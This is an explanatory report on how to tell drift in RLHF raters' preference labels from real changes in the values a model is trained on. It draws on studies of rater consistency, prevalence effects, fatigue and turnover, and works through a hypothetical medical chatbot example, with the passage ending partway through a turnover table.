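# Telling drift in human raters' preferences from real change in the values an AI is trained on

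## What are raters' preferences supposed to tell a training process?

Companies train AI chatbots in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but reproduces whatever the text contained, including harmful and useless material. Later stages shape how the model behaves. In one of the most widely used, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The company then trains the model to give the kind of answers people chose.

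The people who choose are called raters, and each recorded choice is a preference label. Companies collect labels over months or years, and the pattern of choices can change in that time. Raters may tire, leave, or start to read their instructions differently. The standards that training should capture may also change, as when doctors revise their advice about a drug. Both kinds of change can affect the labels in the same way, but a company should train its chatbot on the new medical advice and not on its raters' fatigue.

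The rest of this report uses a hypothetical example. Every month, a company building a medical chatbot shows its raters pairs of answers to patients' questions. One answer in each pair is more cautious, for example because it admits uncertainty or tells the patient to see a doctor. Raters prefer the cautious answer 70% of the time in the first month and 60% six months later.

### From a choice to a trained model

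Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps. Raters compare or rank several possible answers to a prompt (the text a user sends to the model). Where more than one rater judged the same answers, the company combines their judgments, for example by majority vote. It then uses the results to train a separate model, called a reward model, to score each answer to a prompt with a single number, giving higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

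*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented early case of training on raters' preferences, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so some 33,000 prompts produced many more comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. The last step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings scored the answers instead. Anything the reward model had learned from those rankings, right or wrong, therefore affected training on prompts that no contractor had judged.

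Labels now tend to arrive in batches. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels every week for six weeks, with the first weeks going largely to calibration. Companies want raters to judge answers from the model in training or a close relative of it, so the answers raters see change as the model does. Many teams also use labels generated by other AI models, though nobody outside the leading companies knows in what proportion. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot straight from the labels, but they depend on the labels just as much.

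### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. If the cautious answer scores 0.85 higher than its rival, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and a rater prefers the cautious answer with probability 1/1.43, or 70%. A preference rate of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41. In the example, the fall from 70% to 60% therefore removes about half of the extra reward that the chatbot gets for being cautious.

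Training uses the formula in reverse: the algorithm searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert presents the formula as a convenient approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

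The formula has no term for the date, so it treats a label from January and a label from July as readings of the same fixed pair of scores. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that if preferences do change, a model built this way treats the change as noise in the labels. Suppose the company pools equal numbers of labels from the first month and the last, and the cautious answer wins 65% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted gap is then 0.62, which is too small for the first month and too large for the last, and the company can't tell from that number that preferences changed. Son and colleagues use a version of the formula in which the scores may depend on time, but a company has to choose that version and record when each rater made each choice.

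### What a label passes through

Several steps separate the standards a company wants to teach from the label it records, and a change at any step can change the label.

The target values are the standards the training should capture, whoever has the right to set them. In the example, the target might be that the chatbot sends people to a doctor when they need one and does not frighten the rest. Companies rarely explain what role raters play. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public.

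Raters usually learn the target from written guidelines. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls it a living document that changes with feedback and new cases. Guidelines for raters can also differ from what the company wants. While the InstructGPT contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. The evaluation guidelines let a much more helpful answer beat a slightly safer one on ordinary tasks, but not in high-stakes fields such as medical advice. A contractor whose views never changed could therefore have picked the bolder medical answer under the training instructions and the cautious one under the evaluation instructions.

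When the guidelines don't cover a case, raters use their own judgment. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that some raters who ranked answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was of no use to people in other countries. Raters can also interpret even a plain word differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each rater can be consistent and still judge something other than what the company intended.

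Expertise does not close this gap. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between pairs of medical answers and also score each answer for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. In about 5,200 comparisons, the clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less safe only 4% of the time. In another 42%, the two answers had the same harmlessness score, so something else decided the choice. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices about as well as accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The 4% figure alone would not support that conclusion, but the ties matter for the example here. If cautious answers also tend to be long, raters who lose patience with long answers will choose fewer cautious ones, even if their views on caution have not changed.

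Finally, the item itself, meaning the prompt and the two answers on the screen, can change a great deal in a few years. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers with an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The rate fell from 26.3% to 0.97%. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the rate fell in every year they covered. The more cautious of two answers might carry a full disclaimer if they came from an older model, but only suggest a check-up if they came from a newer one. A company that compares votes for "the cautious answer" across the two periods is therefore comparing votes for different kinds of answer.

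Outsiders can seldom trace a label back through these steps. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert notes that the link from the written specification to the data, and then to the model's behaviour, remains largely unaudited because companies keep the process closed.

### Five explanations for the fall

Five things could lie behind the drop from 70% to 60%, alone or in combination.

The gap could be due to chance. If the company collected 100 labels in each of the two months and the underlying rate stayed at 65%, a gap of ten points or more, up or down, would still appear about one time in seven. With 1,000 labels in each month, such a gap would appear only a few times in a million. Both figures assume that the labels are independent, which they are not when a handful of raters supply most of them. If chance is the explanation, the company has nothing to fix and should pool the labels.

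A mix shift is a change in the prompts or answers that raters see, while the raters judge as before. Suppose raters prefer the cautious answer 80% of the time when the patient has chest pain and 50% of the time when the patient has a mild cold. If chest pain makes up two thirds of the questions in the first month and one third in the last, the overall rate falls from 70% to 60%, even though no rater has changed their mind. The new labels are as good as the old ones. The reward model takes in both the prompt and the answer, so with enough examples of each condition it can learn to reward caution strongly for chest pain and hardly at all for colds. But the company can't use its monthly averages to compare raters' preferences over time, because each average covers a different mix of questions.

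Turnover changes who does the rating, while each individual's judgments stay the same. For instance, people without medical training might replace nurses on the rating team. The reward model then learns a different group's preferences, and whether the company should reweight the labels depends on which group's judgments are closer to the target. The effect can be small. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels were used in training. But all of those contractors had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about replacing nurses with laypeople.

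Rater drift is a change over time in how raters judge that does not reflect any change in the target values. For example, after rating several thousand medical answers, raters may judge warnings more harshly simply because the warnings have begun to irritate them. A change in raters' choices caused by rewording the guidelines also counts as drift if the target values stay the same. In both cases, the later labels no longer accurately reflect the target values, and the company should correct them, give them less weight or leave them out.

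The remaining possibility is target change. New research might show that needless referrals lead patients to ignore the urgent ones, and the company might decide, with its medical advisers, that the chatbot should reassure people more often. The older labels would then be the misleading ones. Mu and colleagues describe safety data going out of date in this way as guidelines change with the models' abilities and users' behaviour, and they add that fixing it often requires expensive relabelling or new data collection. The 60% may not be the right figure either, because some raters may still be applying the old standard after six months.

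### Two opposite mistakes

The company can go wrong in two ways, and which of them does more harm depends on the case.

A training process can treat drift in raters' preferences as if it were a new value. If raters grow tired of warnings and the company trains the reward model on their latest labels, the extra reward for caution might drop by half. The chatbot would then begin to reassure people who ought to see a doctor, although nobody decided that it should. An automatic update can do this without anyone noticing. Son and colleagues propose giving each label a weight that shrinks with age. If the weight falls by a tenth at every time step, a label ten steps older than another counts for about a third as much. In their experiments this did better than methods that ignore time. But they had built the shifts into the data, for example by switching the reward model that generated the labels,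 and they measured success against the most recent preferences. That standard is right when the target values have changed, but when the raters have drifted, the same weighting makes the chatbot absorb the error sooner.

The company can also mistake a new value for drift and discard it. The target has changed and the raters have kept up with it, but the company takes the original 70% as the norm. It retrains the raters or throws out their recent labels, and the chatbot goes on issuing warnings that the company's own medical advisers no longer want. Ordinary quality control can cause this mistake. Coyne describes companies that check raters against "gold-standard" labels written by the system's designers. If the designers wrote those labels before the target changed, only the raters who have not kept up will pass the check.

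## How often do people change their answer to the same question?

A rater who sees the same two answers twice, under the same instructions, may choose differently the second time. Any method for detecting a shift in preferences has to account for this inconsistency. Researchers measure it by giving people some of the same items again after a delay, and they call the result within-rater or test-retest agreement. Repeating items takes time and money, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes, and Ghafouri and colleagues observe that in most preference datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

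Many raters can change their answer while the overall split stays the same, so counting how many change is not enough. Suppose the company with the medical chatbot shows one pair of answers to 1,000 raters in the first month and again six months later, and the share choosing the cautious answer falls from 70% to 60%. If every rater holds a firm opinion, 100 may have switched to the bolder answer and nobody the other way. If each rater instead picks the cautious answer with a probability of 70% at first and 60% later, about 280 switch away from it and 180 switch to it. The share falls by ten points in both cases, but 10% of raters change their answer in the first and about 46% in the second. If the probability stays at 70%, about 420 raters still change their answer, 210 in each direction, and the share stays at about 70%.

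Changes in people's answers that cancel out are noise. A trend is a net movement in one direction over time, so a researcher looking for one needs to know which way people switched and when.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

The most detailed evidence on repeated choices comes from outside chatbot training. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The study analysed the 404 of its 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions. Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about 45 hours apart.

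Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, so a person who completed all five sessions judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the repeats. They then computed response stability, the share of times a person chose their more frequent choice in a given comparison. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

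An instability of 20% is higher than it sounds, because pure guessing over ten answers gives only about 38%. A person who answered by tossing a coin ten times would give their more common answer about 62% of the time on average, since one side usually comes up more often than the other. If someone departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time, any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time.

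Response stability also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A participant who chose patient A throughout the first two sessions and patient B throughout the last three scores 0.6. So does a participant who went back and forth and ended with the same totals, though only the first pattern looks like a change of mind. The study's design makes it possible to distinguish these patterns, but the score combines disagreement within sessions with disagreement between them. Different answers from one person within a 22-minute session are probably noise, while any extra disagreement between sessions would point to real change.

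*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier, smaller studies of the same kind, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis included 19 people from the first study and 52 from the second. In the second study, participants departed from their usual choice 1% of the time or less on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three that divided them. Only five of the 52 made the same choice every time on all six comparisons.

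People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain these changes. They changed their answers most often when their other choices suggested they valued the two patients about equally. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, choices also split almost evenly when two scores are close, so a company should expect the most noise on close pairs, even from raters whose values are fixed.

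### Did people change how they decided?

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule behind the choices. They fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, which estimates how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then took the models from two sessions, had both predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and computed

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

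If two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between the time gap and model stability.

Much of the disagreement between such models comes from the fitting. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a participant who applied one fixed rule without error, and fitted a model to each session of simulated choices. Those models agreed with one another on only 88% to 90% of all possible pairs, compared with 80% to 85% for models fitted to real people's choices. More than half of the apparent change in people's rules could therefore come from estimating a rule from 60 choices. Keswani and colleagues report no such baseline. But fitting error should be the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight, so it does not explain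 why agreement fell as the gap grew. The correlation is still weak evidence of a trend.

They next split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models fitted to each session | People | Use of features over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at the start, then increasingly one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at the start, then increasingly one |
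| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many throughout, with changing weights |

A median split puts half the people in each group by definition, so the group sizes do not show how many people are unstable in absolute terms. Model stability was also summed over consecutive sessions, so people who completed only three would tend to land in the unstable group unless the sums were adjusted for missed sessions.

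For the last group, Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation, 0.74, between the session number and the total shift in the weights. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks, because the total adds up the shifts from every session so far, all counted as positive numbers, so it rises even if the shifts are random. The narrowing in the first two groups is better evidence, because the researchers measured anew in each session how widely each person spread their weight across the features. That spread fell, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19.

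They could not say why it fell. Participants may have grown tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most to save effort. Or they may have started without a settled view, worked one out by making choices, and ended with a simpler rule that they would stand by. Both explanations predict the same choices, but an AI system should learn from the early sessions if the first is right and from the late ones if the second is. The researchers asked people who finished all five sessions to describe how they had decided, and those in the first two groups tended to name more features than their choices reflected. That could mean that tired people still believed the neglected features mattered, or that people don't know their own rules very well. The researchers asked only once, at the end, so the answers can't show whether anyone's stated view had changed.

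People with unstable answers were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of only 5 points but was less accurate than the individual networks for every group. Neither gap is evidence of a trend over time, since random answers are hard to predict whenever a person gives them.

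In a second, more informative test, the researchers trained a model on a single session and tracked its errors over later sessions. In three of the four cases they tried, errors in the doubly unstable group rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training. Noise alone would have produced a high but steady error rate. The rise was a few percentage points at most, over little more than a week.

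### Scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two public datasets on chatbots. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses on a scale up to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Exact repeats were scarce, so the researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for pairs with similar lists. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, raters were inconsistent on 20% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). A robustness check with a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

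It also depends on treating similar items as identical. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 44 had the same prompt, the same response and the same chatbot. In one of these cases, a rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical exchanges received consistent scores, so the cases don't show how often such large reversals happen.

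All 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs make the same request in different words. In the other four, Ghafouri and colleagues judge one prompt to be more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. In just over 100 cases, a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. An appendix classes those ratings as consistent, yet the 240 inconsistencies include them. The three reworded pairs are a better measure of inconsistency. Their two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time, and by 16 to 30 points about another 12% of the time. Even these differences mix sensitivity to wording with ordinary noise, and they involve no comparison over time.

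Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. For this different measure of inconsistency, they sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance they would expect in a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as they did in general.

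This measure uses no repeated items. The ratio is high for a rater who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones and low for a rater who gives every privacy question a 90, so the filter may have removed some of the more discerning raters. It certainly removed the more lenient ones, because raters with high ratios gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average.

The 18.6% may also overstate the effect of the filter. The appendix describes simulated votes among five raters at a time. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Those 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the 18.6% comes from adding the two, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts.

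### Raters who stay steady

Other studies find much less movement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters gave pairs of AI responses a score for form, a score for meaning and an overall score, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. Their scores changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. An average of 0.25 could mean that one score in four changed by one point and the rest stayed the same. Scoring a pair is a different task from choosing the better response, but the result shows that people can give repeatable judgments about AI-written text.

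The longest records come from image labelling. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed thousands of online workers for three to nine months as they described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Individual workers' accuracy changed by about three points, up or down.

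The researchers judged accuracy by the majority vote of other workers, which would hide any drift the workers all shared. To check for this, they sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority vote matched the old one 99.3% of the time.

These results are only partly reassuring for a company that collects preferences. The tasks had right answers, such as whether a zebra in a picture has stripes. Accuracy also held steady partly because of which workers stayed. In a follow-up experiment, Hata and colleagues showed some workers their accuracy and rejected work from anyone below 96%. Of the 267 people in that condition, 200 stopped working once they fell below that threshold. While accuracy held, workers who checked answers became about 25% faster, and those who wrote descriptions used less varied wording over time. A company that tracked only accuracy would have missed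 both changes, and similar changes in habit could affect which answer a rater picks in preference labelling.

Averages can also hide changes in individual raters. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) re-examined a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories in a single session. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. Nine of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. If every worker had been steady at 95%, chance would have produced only one or two falls of that size, although less accurate workers' scores vary more by chance.

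Mou and colleagues highlighted three of the 18 workers, whose accuracy changed in different ways. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then declined sharply. Another fell to around 15% for a short stretch and recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined, and partly recovered. Comparing the first half of the session with the second shows only that accuracy fell in all three cases. It would miss a lapse in the middle that lowered both halves equally. Such declines were rare here, at 0.7% of workers, but one worker in a small team can supply a large share of the labels. In Hata and colleagues' study of image labellers, a fifth of the workers did about 90% of the work.

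### Which designs can show a trend?

Asking the same question again a few minutes later measures noise, because little else has time to change. It may understate the noise if people remember their first answer. Regular checks against known answers can reveal a trend in accuracy, as in the image studies, but only for questions with a fixed correct answer. Comparing answers to items that are only similar can't show whether a difference comes from noise, a trend, or a sensible response to a real difference between the items.

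When people label the same items in two rounds, what the results can show depends on what the researchers compute. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a design in which people label the same texts before and after a long period of labelling, which is well suited to finding the effects of practice. One of its measures is each person's agreement with their own earlier labels. Low agreement could mean that people learned something or that they answer erratically, and only the direction of the changes can help to tell which.

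For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective a set of texts was, and two of them later rescored some of the texts. In the first round, the raters' scores were barely correlated. In the second, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores. The same amount of random error in both rounds would not produce this pattern, so the two raters had either become more careful or moved towards a shared standard. The researchers chose the texts for rescoring according to how far apart the first scores were, which exaggerates the contrast, and two people are a small sample.

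A third round of the same items would help further, because lasting change can build up from one round to the next, while random error does not. Even a clear trend would not show whether people's judgment had improved or deteriorated, which Keswani and colleagues also could not determine.

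## What moves the labels when the values stay the same?

Mix shift, turnover and rater drift can each arise in several ways, and a company can also change where it gets its feedback. Any of these could explain part of the fall from 70% to 60% in the medical chatbot example. They differ in how fast they act and in which topics and raters they affect, which gives a company some idea of where to look for the cause.

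### Better models make closer pairs

As a chatbot improves, the weaker answer in each pair improves too, and the two answers differ less in quality. Suppose newer versions of the bolder answer also explain when to see a doctor, and the gap in Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41. The cautious answer's win rate then falls from 70% to 60%, although the raters apply the same standard.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chatbots, describes something like this. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and asked raters how much better the chosen answer was. Over the weeks, the share of pairs where raters called the chosen answer "negligibly better" or were unsure rose sharply, and the share where they called it "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to raters increasingly having to choose between two equally good answers.

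That is plausible, but other things changed in the same weeks. Meta added raters, existing raters grew familiar with the task, and the company deliberately collected longer conversations. Raters who had become harder to impress would also have marked more pairs as near-ties. The batches illustrate mix shift well but are weak evidence of how much of the trend it caused.

Companies also change the prompts on purpose. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it made prompts more complex after each round of training, targeting areas where the model lagged. When prompts change this way, each monthly average covers a different and harder set of questions than the last.

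Batches can differ so much that a reward model trained on earlier ones does little better than chance on later ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated rounds of training for a chatbot in public use. Reward models trained on earlier batches predicted raters' choices in later batches only 55% to 60% of the time for one kind of conversation and 50% to 55% for another, where chance is 50%. Adding a new batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch but made no significant difference on the older ones. The researchers suggest that each batch captured its own pattern of preferences. They attribute the worst scores to a shift in the data or a harder task, but rater turnover, rater drift, or a run of pairs too close for anyone to predict could also produce low scores.

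A mix shift should appear at about the same time in the labels of every rater who sees the new items. It usually appears as a step when a new model version or set of prompts comes in, though weekly model updates will produce many small steps that look like a slope. The shift should be largest on the topics where the prompts or answers changed most. If raters see an old pair of answers again, they should choose as they did before.

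### When clear cases become rare

Training also makes bad answers less common, and people judge a borderline case differently when they have seen few clear ones. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested this in seven experiments with Harvard students. In the experiment closest to rating AI outputs, 84 students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, one at a time. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using average ratings from about 360 other people. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch.

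For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. This second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often in the last 48 trials than in the first 48, while the group with a constant share did not. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that people widen a category as clear examples of it become rare.

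In experiments with coloured dots, participants began to call purplish dots blue when blue dots became rare. They still did so when researchers told them in advance that blue dots would become less common, asked them to stay consistent, or offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. A sudden drop had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

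The finding has held up less strongly elsewhere. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) copied the design of the ethics study with 138 students in Germany, who judged whether descriptions of a person's behaviour were signs of mental illness. The students again widened the category as clear cases became rare, but the effect was small. The researchers estimated that a study of that size had only about a 65% chance of detecting it.

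People who search for rare targets often make the opposite mistake. In simulated baggage screening, they miss a much larger share of the guns and knives when 2% of the bags contain one than when half do. This low-prevalence effect occurs mainly because people require stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from other objects changes little.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback can determine which way people's judgments shift when one category becomes rarer. They analysed data from 51 people who judged coloured dots twice, once with feedback on whether each answer was right and once without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they had feedback and more willing when they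 didn't.

To illustrate their explanation, suppose a rater flags 90% of harmful answers and, by mistake, 10% of harmless ones. If half of 100 answers are harmful, the rater flags 50 and makes ten errors, five false alarms and five misses. If only ten are harmful, the same rater flags 18 and again makes ten errors, but nine are now false alarms. Without feedback, the rater notices only that they are flagging fewer answers, may suspect that they have become too lenient, and starts to flag more borderline answers. A rater who gets feedback sees that nearly every mistake is a false alarm and starts to flag fewer.

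Feedback can also have a lasting effect. In a second experiment, with 48 people and a set of rounded and bumpy shapes, those who received feedback first kept their stricter threshold after it stopped, and their category did not widen.

There is more evidence for the low-prevalence effect than for the widening. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. On average, people were 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, a very large effect. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with none. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include. Summaries of performance after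 each block of trials made no clear difference, but all the evidence on them comes from one publication.

Expertise offers limited protection against these shifts. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), medical professionals and novices looked for abnormal blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report abnormal cells, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found that people become more reluctant even without feedback if they know that targets are rare. As targets become rarer, people most reliably widen their definition of a target when they get no feedback, don't know how common targets are, and have no clear standard for identifying them.

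Raters who look for rare harmful outputs may therefore start to flag more or fewer of them, depending on how the company runs the job. Raters who judge whether an answer is "harmful" under a loosely worded guideline, and never learn whether they were right, will probably widen the category. Raters who search long conversations for something specific that they know is rare, such as a leaked phone number, will probably miss more of it. Many companies include a few test items with known answers, so their raters fall somewhere between these two cases. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody knows how such occasional feedback affects the threshold.

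In all of these experiments, people judged one item at a time, in sessions lasting minutes or hours. A rater who chooses the better of two answers doesn't have to decide whether either one crosses a threshold, so preference labels may move less. The threshold matters most when the guidelines require raters to rule out any harmful answer before comparing the rest. In the medical example, raters who widened their idea of a dangerous answer would choose the cautious one more often, and the 70% would rise. If rarity caused the fall to 60%, the raters have probably become less likely to judge an answer dangerous.

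The change in labels should track the share of clear cases as it rises or falls. When people widen a category, their verdicts change mainly on borderline items. When they narrow it, they may also start to miss some obvious cases, as participants in the dot experiment did.

### Strain, fatigue and changes from day to day

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material, high workloads and insecure contracts may strain raters and change which answers they reward. They expect strained raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and are slow to give advice. In the medical example, these raters might vote more often for the answer that soothes a frightened patient and less often for the one that sends the patient to a doctor.

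A natural objection is that individual moods cancel out across thousands of labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk answer it with a short calculation. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the soothing answer, f the share of labels that raters give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the probability. The probability across all labels is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

If raters are under strain for 20% of the labels and strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or three points. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47. Random errors point in both directions and average out as labels accumulate, but this shift remains because it always points the same way. With a million labels, the company would measure the 53% very precisely and still be wrong about what unstrained raters prefer. The shift can occur even if raters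 don't influence one another. If their errors are also correlated, the shift stays the same size but becomes harder to measure.

Moving from 0.50 to 0.53 changes the difference between the two answers' rewards by about 0.12. That is small for one pair, but training can magnify it if it recurs across a whole class of prompts. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight λ, for moving the chatbot too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, a change of Δr in the reward difference multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δr/λ). With λ at 0.1, a change of 0.12 makes those odds about 3.3 times as high. Real training won't match this formula exactly, and how far a trait spreads depends on what else the reward model favours.

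The calculation shows that a shared shift would matter if it existed, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of one from preference raters. The documented strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material for long periods. Some of the same firms and workers may also do preference rating, but public sources seldom show how much the two workforces overlap. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

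A company could check the hypothesis against its own records. If distressing prompts cause strain directly, a rater's choices should drift within a session as those prompts accumulate, mainly on emotional topics. If the strain carries over from moderation work, the choices should change after a period of that work, even when the preference prompts are mild. Raters who share a vendor and a schedule should shift together. If labels stay stable after controlling for the topic, the model version and the wording of the guidelines, the hypothesis loses much of its support.

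The evidence for ordinary lapses in individual raters is better, though it comes from other kinds of labelling. Mou and colleagues highlighted three people who sorted images, and the two whose accuracy changed more gradually had both passed the attention checks. Such checks are better at catching people who have stopped trying than people who are slowly becoming less careful.

A rater can also label differently from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying. Among items from one group of recent papers, one of them marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the pair labelled on a different day. That person's rate was flat within each batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second was labelled, so the labeller may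 have returned more alert to antithesis or less patient with it. The study also hid 80 repeated items among the rest. This person changed two of them to "annoying" and none the other way, which was too few changes to confirm or rule out a shift in standard.

### New raters

Turnover alone could produce the whole fall from 70% to 60%. Suppose 20 raters supply equal numbers of labels for the medical chatbot. Sixteen of them have worked in hospitals and choose the cautious answer 75% of the time. The other four, who have not, choose it 50% of the time. Over six months, eight of the hospital workers leave, and the company replaces them with people from outside medicine.

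| | Raters who choose caution 75% of the time | Raters who choose caution 50% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 16 | 4 | 70% |
| Six months later | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| The 12 who stayed, in either month | 8 | 4 | 67% |

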